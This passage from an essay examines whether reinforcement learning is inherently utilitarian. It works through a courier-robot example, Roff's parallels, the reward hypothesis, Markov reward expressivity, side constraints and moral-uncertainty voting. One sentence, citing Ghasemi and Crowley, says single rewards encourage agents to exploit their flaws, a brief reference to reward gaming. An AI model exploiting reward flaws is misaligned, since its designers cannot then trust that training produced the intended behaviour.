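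Exact solutions are rarely practical. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take a computer thousands of years. Programs have to approximate the solution, and they can play superbly even if they make very bad decisions in positions that never come up against expert opponents.

### Learning from trips

The robot may not know the probabilities in advance, in which case it has to learn from experience. In a method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step:

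Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next state. The step size α determines how much of that gap each update closes.

Suppose there is no penalty, every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. On the robot's first trip through the garden, the estimate for entering it stays at 0, because the estimate for the next state is still 0. Delivery then raises the estimate for the final action from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the discounted estimate for the next state is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for entering the garden rises halfway from 0 to 4.5, reaching 2.25. It rises to 4.5 on the third trip and approaches 9 after many more.

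The robot updates its policy by switching to whichever action has the highest estimate. It also has to try other actions occasionally, or it might never find out what the road is worth. When a problem is too large for a table of estimates, programs use neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes actor-critic methods, in which one network selects actions and another estimates how good they are.

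### One calculation for several purposes

The figures of 10 and 3 could come from a company that cares only about profit, and earns a fee of 10 for each delivery and pays a fine of 3 for trespass. They could also come from someone who wants to maximise welfare, if the parcel increases the recipient's welfare by 10 units and the intrusion reduces the gardener's by 3. Or they could come from a designer who wants robots to stay off private land and picked a penalty large enough to keep them out. In each case the routes are worth 6 and 7.29, and training favours the same policy.

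The three would disagree if circumstances changed. If the gardener turned out to enjoy visits from robots, the welfare-maximiser would remove the penalty, but the company would keep it as long as there was a fine. If a delivery were worth 20, the garden route would be worth −3 + 18 = 15 and the road 14.58, so the robot would trespass. The company would accept this, but the designer who wanted the rule obeyed would have to raise the penalty.

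Researchers have used this freedom to give similar programs different moralities. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the programs play games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all of them do. The programs receive rewards modelled on utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics instead of the games' own payoffs.

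For example, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A program rewarded with its own points does best to cheat, whatever the other player does. A program rewarded with the players' combined points does best to cooperate, which makes the total 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a cheat. A program whose only reward is a penalty for cheating cooperators does best to cooperate with them, but against a cheat both moves earn the same reward.

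*From computational ethics to morality* (2023) uses the theory of reinforcement learning to defend the idea of an "objective ethics", which it identifies with the best policy for a given reward function. A finite Markov decision process always has at least one best policy, whatever the reward function, even if the reward has nothing to do with morality. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine which reward function is the moral one. The paper acknowledges that the reward function is the main point that still needs thought.

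Classifying such systems by moral theory can also be misleading. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) matches utilitarianism with reward functions, deontology with absolute boundaries, and virtue ethics with policy priors, which are built-in leanings towards certain ways of acting. But the courier's designer used a reward function to make the courier obey a rule. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed research on ethical reinforcement learning and classified eleven papers as consequentialist, twelve as deontological and four as virtue ethics. They counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms, so for some papers the label may mean little more than that.

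### Roff's three parallels

Roff thinks the logic of reinforcement learning connects it to utilitarianism, whatever the designers intend. On her account, the classic utilitarian uses pleasure and pain as a signal of what is good and chooses the act that will produce the most good in the long run. The learner likewise uses reward as its signal and chooses the action with the highest long-run value. She supports the comparison with three parallels.

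Roff argues that utilitarianism and reinforcement learning both locate the good outside the agent. Utilitarianism is not egoism, Roff says, because it tells people to fit their actions to a good that exists independently of them, and a learner's reward likewise comes from outside and is beyond its control. But the textbook calls reward external because the agent cannot change it at will, so even a reward computed inside a robot's own body counts as part of the environment. A purely self-interested agent can also respond to something external in this sense, as the courier company does when it avoids a trespass fine that it cannot change.

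Roff also points out that reinforcement learning and utilitarianism both pursue a goal by maximising, and that both face disputes about how far ahead to look. Maximising is her best parallel, since it is central to reinforcement learning and to classic utilitarianism. But it is just as central to an egoist's plan to get as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime, so it is not specific to utilitarianism.

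Roff also compares a policy to utilitarianism used as a decision procedure. She can use the Bellman equation to answer the objection that training resembles rule consequentialism. For a single agent that can tell all the states apart, the best policy is the one that takes a best action in every state, so assessing policies and assessing acts lead to the same choices. The choices can differ when an agent cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions, or when many agents have to share one policy.

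Roff's illustrations of utilitarian reasoning mostly describe egoists. Her utilitarian picks an option because she herself will get the most pleasure from it. Another example is someone who jumps a queue because his own time seems more valuable to him, whereas a utilitarian would add up the delay to everyone behind. Roff also describes a father who plays pushpin, a children's game, and ignores his children, and says that this looks wrong only when we bring in some further goal. But utilitarians already count the children's welfare, so they can criticise him without a further goal.

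Roff anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in ethics and mathematics. She replies that the history shows otherwise, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility has roots in Bentham, and Richard Bellman, after whom the equation is named, built on their work. But a shared history does not give the terms the same meaning. The malicious man who wants his rival to lose her job has a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, even though he does not follow Bentham.

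Roff is more persuasive when she says that designing a reward is a moral choice, which people can make without noticing. Before the designers added the penalty, the courier's reward gave the gardener no weight, though perhaps nobody had decided that she didn't matter. Roff compares harmful side effects like this one with utilitarianism's difficulty in protecting rights. But this harm arises because the reward leaves out the gardener's welfare, which a utilitarian would have included in the total.

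### Testing the comparison claim by claim

Reinforcement learning is not utilitarian by nature, because the algorithm requires few of the separate claims that make up utilitarianism.

| Moral claim | What the algorithm does | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Only consequences matter | Permits it; requires it only if an act counts as part of its own outcome | The penalty can be for entering the garden, even if no harm follows |
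| Only the best will do | Requires it as the aim of training | 7.29 beats 6, and would beat 7.28 |
| Only welfare makes outcomes good | Permits it | The 10 can be the recipient's welfare or the company's fee |
| Everyone's welfare counts (impartiality) | Permits it | Without a penalty, the gardener counts for nothing |
| Equal benefits and harms have equal weight | Permits it | Halving the gardener's weight makes the garden route worth 7.5, so the robot trespasses |
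| The ranking is agent-neutral | Permits it | The penalty can be for this robot's trespasses or for any robot's |
| The timing of welfare does not matter | Conflicts with it if γ is below 1; permits it if γ is 1 | The same delivery is worth 9 at step 1 and 7.29 at step 3 |
| Actual results make acts right | Conflicts with it, because the standard is expected return | The robot may go by road on a day when the garden would have been better |

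**Consequences.** A reward can depend on the action as well as the state that follows. Someone who thinks that trespass is wrong in itself can attach the penalty to the act. The robot will still choose its route by comparing total rewards, and in Pettit's broad sense the trespass is a consequence of taking that route. On a narrower definition of consequences, the reward can depend on other things too.

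A program that has learned from consequences may act without predicting them. Cushman (2013) describes one kind of learning that attaches value directly to actions, based on past reward and punishment, without representing what made them rewarding. Another kind uses a model of cause and effect to predict outcomes and selects actions by their expected value. After enough trips, a courier program of the first kind turns towards the road because "road" has the higher number, without representing the parcel's arrival. People may learn to follow rules in a similar way. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, by Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which people came to rely more on cost-benefit reasoning or on moral rules, depending on which had led to better outcomes.

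**Maximising.** The aim of reinforcement learning is always the highest expected return, though real programs often fall short. Gabriel mentions *quantilizers*, a proposed design that would make a program indifferent between the options in a top tier of good outcomes. Roff suggests looking for a way to signal that a learner has had enough reward. Both proposals change the aim, which supports the view that maximising is built into ordinary reinforcement learning. This is one reason Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could first solve the technical problem of aligning AI and then give it any moral principles they liked.

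A reward can penalise a robot for its own acts only, or for every robot's acts. Suppose one courier robot could trespass once and thereby stop two others from trespassing. If it loses 3 points only for its own trespasses, it loses 3 by intervening and nothing by staying out, so it stays out. If it loses 3 points for every trespass by any robot, it loses 3 by intervening and 6 by staying out, so it intervenes. The algorithm works equally well with either reward, but only the second gives all the robots the same aim. Roff notes that utilitarians face this choice too.

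**Timing.** With γ = 0.9, a reward 22 steps away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. If rewards measured people's welfare, the agent would give some people's welfare less weight simply because they benefit later. Lowering γ can make the agent more or less willing to cause immediate harm, depending on when the benefits arrive. With γ = 0.5, the garden route is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and the road only 1.25, so the robot trespasses despite the penalty.

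The conflict is avoidable in tasks that end. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows γ = 1 for these, and the courier's routes are then worth 7 and 10. If the recipient dislikes waiting, a utilitarian can give a late delivery a lower reward, so that delay matters only because it affects her. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when γ is 0.9.

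Discounting can also represent risk. If the robot had a 10 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each step, its expected *undiscounted* rewards from the two routes would be 9 and 7.29, the same as before. A utilitarian accepts giving less weight to benefits that are less likely, and objects only if the designer discounts benefits that are certain.

**Chance.** Suppose there is no penalty, but the gate at the far end of the garden is sometimes locked, which prevents the robot from delivering. If the gate is open 80 per cent of the time, the short route through the garden is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the road is slightly better. On most days, though, the garden would have given a higher return. Moore would say that crossing it would have been right on those days, while a consequentialist who goes by expected value would approve of the road. Roff recognises that the expected-value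 version of consequentialism is the closest to reinforcement learning. Actual rewards still matter in training because the robot uses them to estimate expected rewards.

### Pleasure and self-interest

Roff's description of the learner as a "hedonistic act utilitarian" combines two ideas that do not fit together easily. If the reward is the learner's own pleasure, a learner that maximises it and counts nobody else's is an egoistic hedonist. If the reward measures everyone's welfare, the learner maximises what a utilitarian would, but we no longer have a reason to call the reward *its* pleasure. A person who enjoys only other people's happiness could fit both descriptions, but to say so we would have to know that she feels enjoyment.

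The mathematics gives a further reason to doubt that reward is pleasure. Suppose a security robot patrols forever and receives −1 whenever it finds a door unlocked and 0 otherwise. If we add 1 to every reward, it receives 0 for an unlocked door and 1 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the value of every state rises by 10, so the best policy stays the same. The two reward schemes are equivalent for the algorithm, but a hedonist would see a great difference between a life of occasional pain and no pleasure and a life of frequent pleasure and no pain.

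The equivalence does not hold for tasks that end. If we add 2 to each of the courier's rewards and remove the penalty, the garden route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The road is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 0.729 × 12 ≈ 14.17, because the robot collects the extra points for longer. The zero point therefore affects whether prolonging an episode increases its value, much as a hedonist cares whether more life would bring pleasure or pain. This similarity is mathematical and gives us no evidence that the robot feels anything.

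One could instead compare pleasure with the difference between the reward a program gets and the reward it expected. Learning methods use this difference to correct their estimates, but the program does not maximise it, so the comparison would no longer support the claim that the program pursues pleasure.

Maximising "its own" reward does not make the learner an egoist. An egoist gives special weight to her own welfare, and a reward may have nothing to do with the robot's welfare, if it has any. The textbook describes reward as a way for designers to communicate what they want the agent to achieve. If the courier's penalty measures distress to the gardener, a policy that avoids the penalty spares the gardener, and it would be odd to call that selfish just because the penalty is in the robot's training data. Whether a trained system comes to want reward for its own sake is a separate question,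 which we can answer only by studying such systems.

### One number and many reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik use reward as a stand-in for the agent's interest and apply four groups of evaluative terms to the parts of a learning system. They find that these terms apply differently to rewards than to actions or policies.

| Part of the system | Good, bad, better | Right, wrong, required | Fitting, justified | Reason for, reason against |
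|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | No | No | Yes, with difficulties |
| Action in a state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Rewards come in degrees, so they match claims about goodness rather than rightness. An action can be bad at the moment the robot takes it and still be right overall. If the penalty for trespass were only 1, entering the garden would bring a negative reward, but the whole route would be worth −1 + 9 = 8, more than the road's 7.29. The best policy would then include trespassing, so trespassing would be right by the standard of the robot's supposed self-interest.

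Knoks and Slavkovik also call an action fitting if it belongs to the best policy. This seems too broad, given how they explain the term. In their example, someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", and someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does not. A policy records only which action follows which state, so it would not distinguish these donors. To decide whether a robot's response is fitting in this sense, we would need to know what led it to act as well as what it did.

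Knoks and Slavkovik mainly object to how rewards represent reasons. A negative reward for an action could count as a reason against it, but there are usually several different kinds of reasons for and against the same action. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but bad for your health. A single reward allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik find this strange, and doubt that reasons are just numbers that we can always add up.

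A designer could answer that the number can combine several considerations. The courier's penalty of 3 might consist of 2 for damage to the flower beds and 1 for invading the gardener's privacy. The reward function would then distinguish the two, but an ordinary learner receives only the total. It would learn the same policy if the damage counted for 1 and the privacy for 2. From the total alone, it could not tell the gardener what was wrong with crossing her garden, and "It maximised the reward" would be a poor explanation. The lost detail also matters after a justified choice. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to save a drowning child, you still owe your friend an apology because you promised. The robot's total doesn't record the considerations that were outweighed.

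Knoks and Slavkovik think that a moral standard needs a reward function separate from the one for self-interest. They use this to criticise a Pac-Man-playing system by Noothigattu and colleagues. The system switches between a policy trained to score points and one learned from demonstrations of supposedly ethical play, in which the player avoids eating ghosts. The rewards behind the second policy mix points with penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral or immoral. The courier's single reward has the same defect, because we would have to separate the 3 from the 10 to say that a trespass was profitable but wrong.

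They prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give the agent a separate reward function for each value and rank the values by importance. The agent maximises the reward for the highest value first and uses lower values only to choose between options that tie on every higher value. This allows actions to be good in more than one respect, but the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but most philosophers think that keeping a promise can matter more than welfare in other cases.

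Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the list of values includes "achievement", the agent's own objective, which they would not count as a moral value. Achievement can never rank first, but it can rank above other values. A courier that put safety first, delivery second and privacy third would cross any number of private gardens to save one step, as long as nobody got hurt.

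## What a reward function can and cannot express

A reward can deter a robot from trespassing without recording why trespass is wrong. There may also be behaviour that no reward can produce. If so, reward alone could not teach a moral view that requires such behaviour. Richard Sutton doubts that there is any such limit. His *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, is that all our goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of a single number that an agent receives.

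### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues ask what goals must be like for the hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and over lotteries between them. Someone with the goal prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, she always prefers the histories it produces. The discount may vary from one event to the next, so the theory covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

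They then impose five conditions on the preferences. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to histories: she can compare any two lotteries (completeness), her preferences never form a cycle (transitivity), replacing a prize with a better one never makes a lottery worse (independence), and no outcome is too bad to risk if its chance is small enough (continuity). Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared does not satisfy completeness.

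The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. It requires that adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by that event's discount, a fixed number from 0 to 1.

The first four conditions give every history a utility, and we could define the reward at each step as the change in utility. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition lets us write the utility of an event *t* followed by a history *h* as

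u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

so each event has its own reward, whatever came before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five conditions.

Promises are hard to reconcile with the fifth condition. Suppose that meeting a friend at a café and staying at home are equally good unless you have promised to go. The promise makes going better, but the difference in value without it was zero, and multiplying zero by a discount still gives zero. A designer can avoid the problem by treating "goes to the café as promised" as a different event from "goes to the café". The agent's state then has to include the promise.

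### Rewarding obedience

If we already know which action we want in each state, we can simply give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always takes the desired action gets a return of 10 in a task that never ends, and any other action lowers that return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward.

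We used this method to consequentialise every moral theory, giving 1 to permitted outcomes and 0 to forbidden ones. It is just as uninformative here, because we have to work out the whole policy before we can write down the reward.

Skalse and Abate also point out that programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must rank the other policies correctly too. The obedience reward ranks them badly. It places a courier whose only mistake is driving over the gardener above one that takes a wrong turn at each of its first three junctions, because the first loses at most 1 and the second loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

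### Two applicants and one standard

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three more demanding kinds of task, in which a designer specifies one of the following: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. For each kind, the paper proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

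Some of their examples are of little practical interest. For instance, no reward can make one policy better than another from the start if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. But another example has the same structure as a familiar demand for fairness.

Suppose an official sees two applicants, one after the other, and can judge each strictly or leniently. Either standard is acceptable, as long as both applicants get the same one. We try giving these rewards, without discounting:

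| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 5 | 3 |
| Second applicant | 2 | 4 |

Judging both strictly or both leniently earns 7, but being strict with the first and lenient with the second earns 9, so the best policy is unfair. Changing the rewards doesn't help. The two uniform policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two mixed policies, so both pairs have the same combined return. If both uniform policies are optimal, the mixed ones must therefore be optimal too.

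This happens because a reward-maximiser can choose its best action in each state separately. If strictness and leniency are both optimal for the first applicant, and both are optimal for the second, then every combination is optimal. The demand for fairness also breaks the fifth condition, which says that an earlier event can weaken a later preference or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse it. Fairness favours treating the second applicant the same way as the first, so changing the first decision reverses the preference about the second.

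We can solve the problem by including the earlier decision in the state. The official now faces either "second applicant, after a strict decision" or "second applicant, after a lenient decision". We give 1 for matching the earlier decision and 0 for everything else, so the uniform policies get a reward of 1 and the mixed ones get 0. The reward is still Markov, because the state now contains the part of the past that the reward depends on. We similarly included the fairness of the toss in the outcome for the mother who tossed a coin.

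Remembering past decisions can require distinguishing between many possible histories. After twenty applicants, there are more than a million possible records of the official's decisions. For this rule, she only needs to remember the first decision, but the designer has to know that the later ones are irrelevant.

To see how often rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like moral rules, so we cannot infer from this how often rewards would fail to express a moral rule. For any given task, though, their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable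 reward or reports that none exists.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem too strongly, as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. An environment with only one state is a counterexample, because we can always give 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest. The original paper has a more worrying result for anyone who wants a moral rule to apply everywhere. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

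### Sharing, risk and possibility

Suppose we have a separate reward for each person's welfare and want to combine them into one. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking adds up those rewards with fixed weights. They compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem.

For example, a robot has one meal a day to give to either Ann or Ben, for ten days. If each meal earns the same reward whoever gets it, giving Ann all ten is as good as giving them five each. If Ann's meals earn more reward, the robot does best by giving her all ten. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person would want an even split. So would a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of Ann's and Ben's ten-day totals, since √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, while √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16. Taking the square root of each person's meals each day instead would not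 favour an even split, because every day would add √1 + √0 = 1 whoever got the meal.

Ordinary rewards therefore have something in common with utilitarianism, which also ranks outcomes by adding up welfare. But the weights in the sum can be unequal, and an egoist's reward would give everyone else a weight of zero. A reward can also favour equal shares if the state includes memory. If the state records how many meals each person has had, the reward can be 1 for someone's first meal, √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 for the second, and so on. The robot will then share the meals evenly.

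Aversion to risk is also hard to express in a reward function. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would model this caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the rewards cannot generally have the same effect. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. A cautious agent's willingness to gamble may also depend on how much it has already gained, which the current state might not record. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running record of past rewards, called "stock", to the state, and shows that this widens the range of objectives that standard methods can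 optimise.

Instructions about what an agent must be *able* to do cause a different problem. "Always be able to return to the start" tells a robot to keep that option open, whether or not it ever goes back. In a building we know well, we can list the rooms from which the robot could not return and penalise it for entering them. But if someone locks a door overnight, the list may be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that for any given environment, some reward matches such an instruction, but that no single reward matches it in every environment unless the instruction only appears to depend on what is possible.

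### Fines and prohibitions

A designer who believes in a side constraint against trespassing might try to express it as a penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. A reward function that penalises entering a garden, whatever happens next, is not consequentialist in this sense. But a robot that maximises its return still treats the penalty as something to minimise rather than as a constraint.

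Suppose the fine is 3 and γ is 0.9. The courier can cross one garden now. If it stays on the road, it will reach a place where its best plan is to cross a garden at each of the next two steps, because the only alternative is to abandon a valuable parcel. The parcel arrives at the same time either way. The discounted fines total 3 for trespassing now and 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13 for trespassing twice later, so the courier trespasses now. If the fine were a thousand times larger, the totals would be 3,000 and 5,130, and it would still trespass now. A side constraint would forbid the first trespass, just as the ban on lying forbade Nora's lie on Monday even though that lie would have prevented two on Friday.

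A short-sighted robot with γ = 0.5 would behave differently. The fines for trespassing at every later step, forever, add up to exactly 3, so the robot never gains by trespassing now merely to avoid later fines. But it would still trespass for a large enough reward. Skalse and Abate report that γ is almost always above 0.5 in practice, and typically at least 0.9.

**Limits on averages.** In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of other rewards within limits. Suppose we remove the fine and allow the courier an average of 0.1 trespasses per trip, though the gardener may want none. The garden route is then worth 9 and the road 7.29. The best policy is to cross the garden on one trip in ten, chosen at random, which is worth an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 7.46 per trip.

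Limits of this kind also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. Always taking the garden route breaks the limit, so always taking the road is better. Suppose nine in ten trips are cancelled before the robot sets out, whichever plan we adopt. The garden plan then averages 0.1 trespasses per planned trip, which is within the limit, and it becomes the better plan.

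Using several rewards can help with the two applicants. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that involve no randomness, some combination of Markov rewards can characterise that set. For example, we can keep two scores. The first goes up by 1 if the official is strict with the first applicant and down by 1 if she is strict with the second, and the second score does the reverse. If we require both scores to end at zero or above, only the uniform policies pass. But if we require this only of the average scores, an official who tosses a separate coin for each applicant also passes, although she treats them differently half the time.

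Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank values in a lexical ordering, in which lower values only break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity condition and treat one outcome as infinitely bad. The agent first compares how likely each policy is to avoid that outcome, and considers ordinary reward only if the probabilities are equal. Constrained processes sometimes require random choices, and their best fixed policy can depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexical ordering avoids both problems, under an assumption similar to ordinary discounting.

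If trespass is infinitely bad, no parcel is worth any extra risk of it. But the agent would still accept a 10 per cent risk of trespass today to avoid a 20 per cent risk tomorrow. It therefore minimises the risk of violations rather than obeying a side constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only goals that we should never trade off against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon.

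**Removing actions.** The designer can instead remove "enter the garden" from the robot's available actions. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes such a filter, called a "deontic guard". With the filter in place, the robot stays on the road now and abandons the parcel later. As in Nozick's theory, the agent maximises only within the limits that the constraint sets. The method depends on the quality of the filter. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as trespass, and a robot that is switched on in the middle of a garden needs a fallback, since every way out crosses more of it.

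| Method | Will it trespass to gain reward? | Will it trespass once now to avoid two later trespasses? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3 | Yes, if the gain is over 3 | Yes, when γ is 0.9 |
| Limit on the average | Yes, up to the limit | Yes, if one trespass is within the limit and two are not |
| Lexical ordering, fewest trespasses first | No | Yes |
| Removing the action | No | No |

### Moral theories as rewards

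Researchers have also tried to build agents that follow moral theories other than utilitarianism, or several theories at once. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives each theory a function that scores actions much as a reward does, and a *credence*, which is how strongly the agent or its designer believes the theory.

Adding up the theories' scores, weighted by our credence in each theory, requires a common scale, which the theories lack. Suppose that we are equally confident in utilitarianism and in a rule against lying, and that a lie would save 7 units of welfare. The rule does not specify what score a lie should get on the welfare scale. If we set it at −5, the total for lying is 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 1, and the agent lies. If we set it at −10, the total is −1.5, and the agent tells the truth.

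Ecoffet and Lehman therefore combine the theories by voting. In *Nash voting*, each theory has a voting policy that learns to cast a limited budget of votes during an episode to that theory's advantage. The policy may cast all its votes for an option that its theory only slightly prefers, so a compromise that no theory ranks first cannot win. *Variance voting* instead divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary between options.

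Suppose the agent faces two situations equally often, and that a lie would save 1 unit of welfare in the first and 7 in the second. The utilitarian scores are 0.5 above and below their average in the first situation and 3.5 above and below it in the second, so their overall standard deviation is 2.5. Dividing by this, utilitarianism favours lying with a strength of 0.2 in the first situation and 1.4 in the second. The rule against lying counts against it with a strength of 1 in both, whether a lie is scored at −5 or −10. If the agent gives utilitarianism and the rule equal credence, it tells the truth when little is at stake and lies when a lot is. Ross might well have given the same advice, though he did not think there was a formula for reaching it.

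Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which saving several people means harming someone else. They found that agents uncertain between moral theories could avoid the extreme behaviour of agents committed to one theory, though Nash voting often failed to stabilise. Variance voting remains close to ordinary reward maximisation, and if the standard deviations are fixed, it is equivalent to learning from a single reward that is a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores.

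In 2024 Tennant and colleagues gave moral rewards to agents built from language models. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they used separate reward functions for utilitarian and deontological conduct in game-theoretic problems, and the trained model applied what it had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the training was long and the test games were very like the training games, so it is hard to tell how far the learning generalises. It also objects that the rewards depended only on the model's decisions, not its reasoning. Decisions alone may not show which theory a model has learned, since a utilitarian and someone who follows a rule against cheating cooperators will both cooperate with a cooperative partner.

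A moral utility function can also guide training without serving as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses utility functions from economics to calculate which choices would maximise utility for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then learns to imitate these choices from worked examples.

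Ghasemi and Crowley criticise both rules and rewards from the standpoint of virtue ethics. They argue that rules are brittle in ambiguous or changing situations and do not produce lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit its flaws. They would prefer to train stable dispositions and test them by changing the agent's partners or reversing its incentives. Their paper is a plan for research and contains no new experiments.

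One method they recommend starts with a model policy that represents virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λL, where L measures how far its action probabilities are from the model's, and λ determines how much this matters. Suppose the model policy is honest 90 per cent of the time and each dishonest act earns one extra point. If *p* is the agent's probability of being honest, it maximises

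(1 − p) − λ(0.9 − p)²

and the best *p* is 0.9 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 the agent is honest 40 per cent of the time, and with λ = 10 it is honest 85 per cent of the time. Ghasemi and Crowley report that, in an earlier experiment with a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, agents likewise moved closer to the model policy as λ increased.

The penalty depends on the agent's general tendency, not on any one act, which suits virtue ethics better than an ordinary fine. But with λ = 10, raising the gain from dishonesty to five points lowers the agent's honesty from 85 to 65 per cent. Someone whose honesty varied like this with the size of the bribe would not have the virtue of honesty. The method would also fail the authors' own test of reversing incentives unless λ were very large.

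### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. They also thought a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that intelligent agents have several goals, and that weighted sums cannot capture every way of balancing them. Suppose a courier has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for privacy, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for privacy, and a compromise scores 4 on each. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise is always worth 4, and at least one of the extremes is worth 5 or more. No weighting therefore selects the compromise,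 although many people would choose it. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 on each goal, but every trip would sacrifice one goal completely.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make it easier for an agent to adapt. If the courier's owner starts to care more about privacy, an agent that has learned about speed and privacy separately can change its behaviour almost at once. An agent that has seen only the total has no basis for adjusting. Animals seem to keep their goals separate too. They need to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and sex without necessarily representing reproduction as a goal.

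The biological argument does not refute the reward hypothesis, because an animal with several internal signals could still make choices that a single reward would produce. Silver and his co-authors are right about risk if the state records enough of the past, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that changing the reward alone is generally not enough.

Keeping several rewards also does not determine what an agent should do when they conflict. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that multi-objective learning can find the efficient trade-offs without choosing among them. The designer still needs a rule for that choice. If the preferences behind the rule satisfy all five of Bowling's conditions, some single reward would lead to the same choices, and the separate rewards are useful mainly for learning and explanation. Some rules do not meet all five conditions. Lexical ordering violates continuity, and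 limits on averages violate both continuity and independence. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a number for each pair of options, which measures how strongly one is preferable to the other. These numbers could represent even Rosa's circular preferences among fruit, which no single reward can.

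## What systems trained on reward do in practice

We can infer from a system's reward function alone which behaviour its training favours, but not what the trained system is trying to do or whether it has anything like a view about right and wrong. People who call reward-trained systems consequentialists often conflate three claims: that training selects for reward, that the trained system aims at reward, and that it reasons morally as a consequentialist. The first claim follows from how the algorithms work. The other two could be true of some systems and false of others, and researchers have begun to test them.

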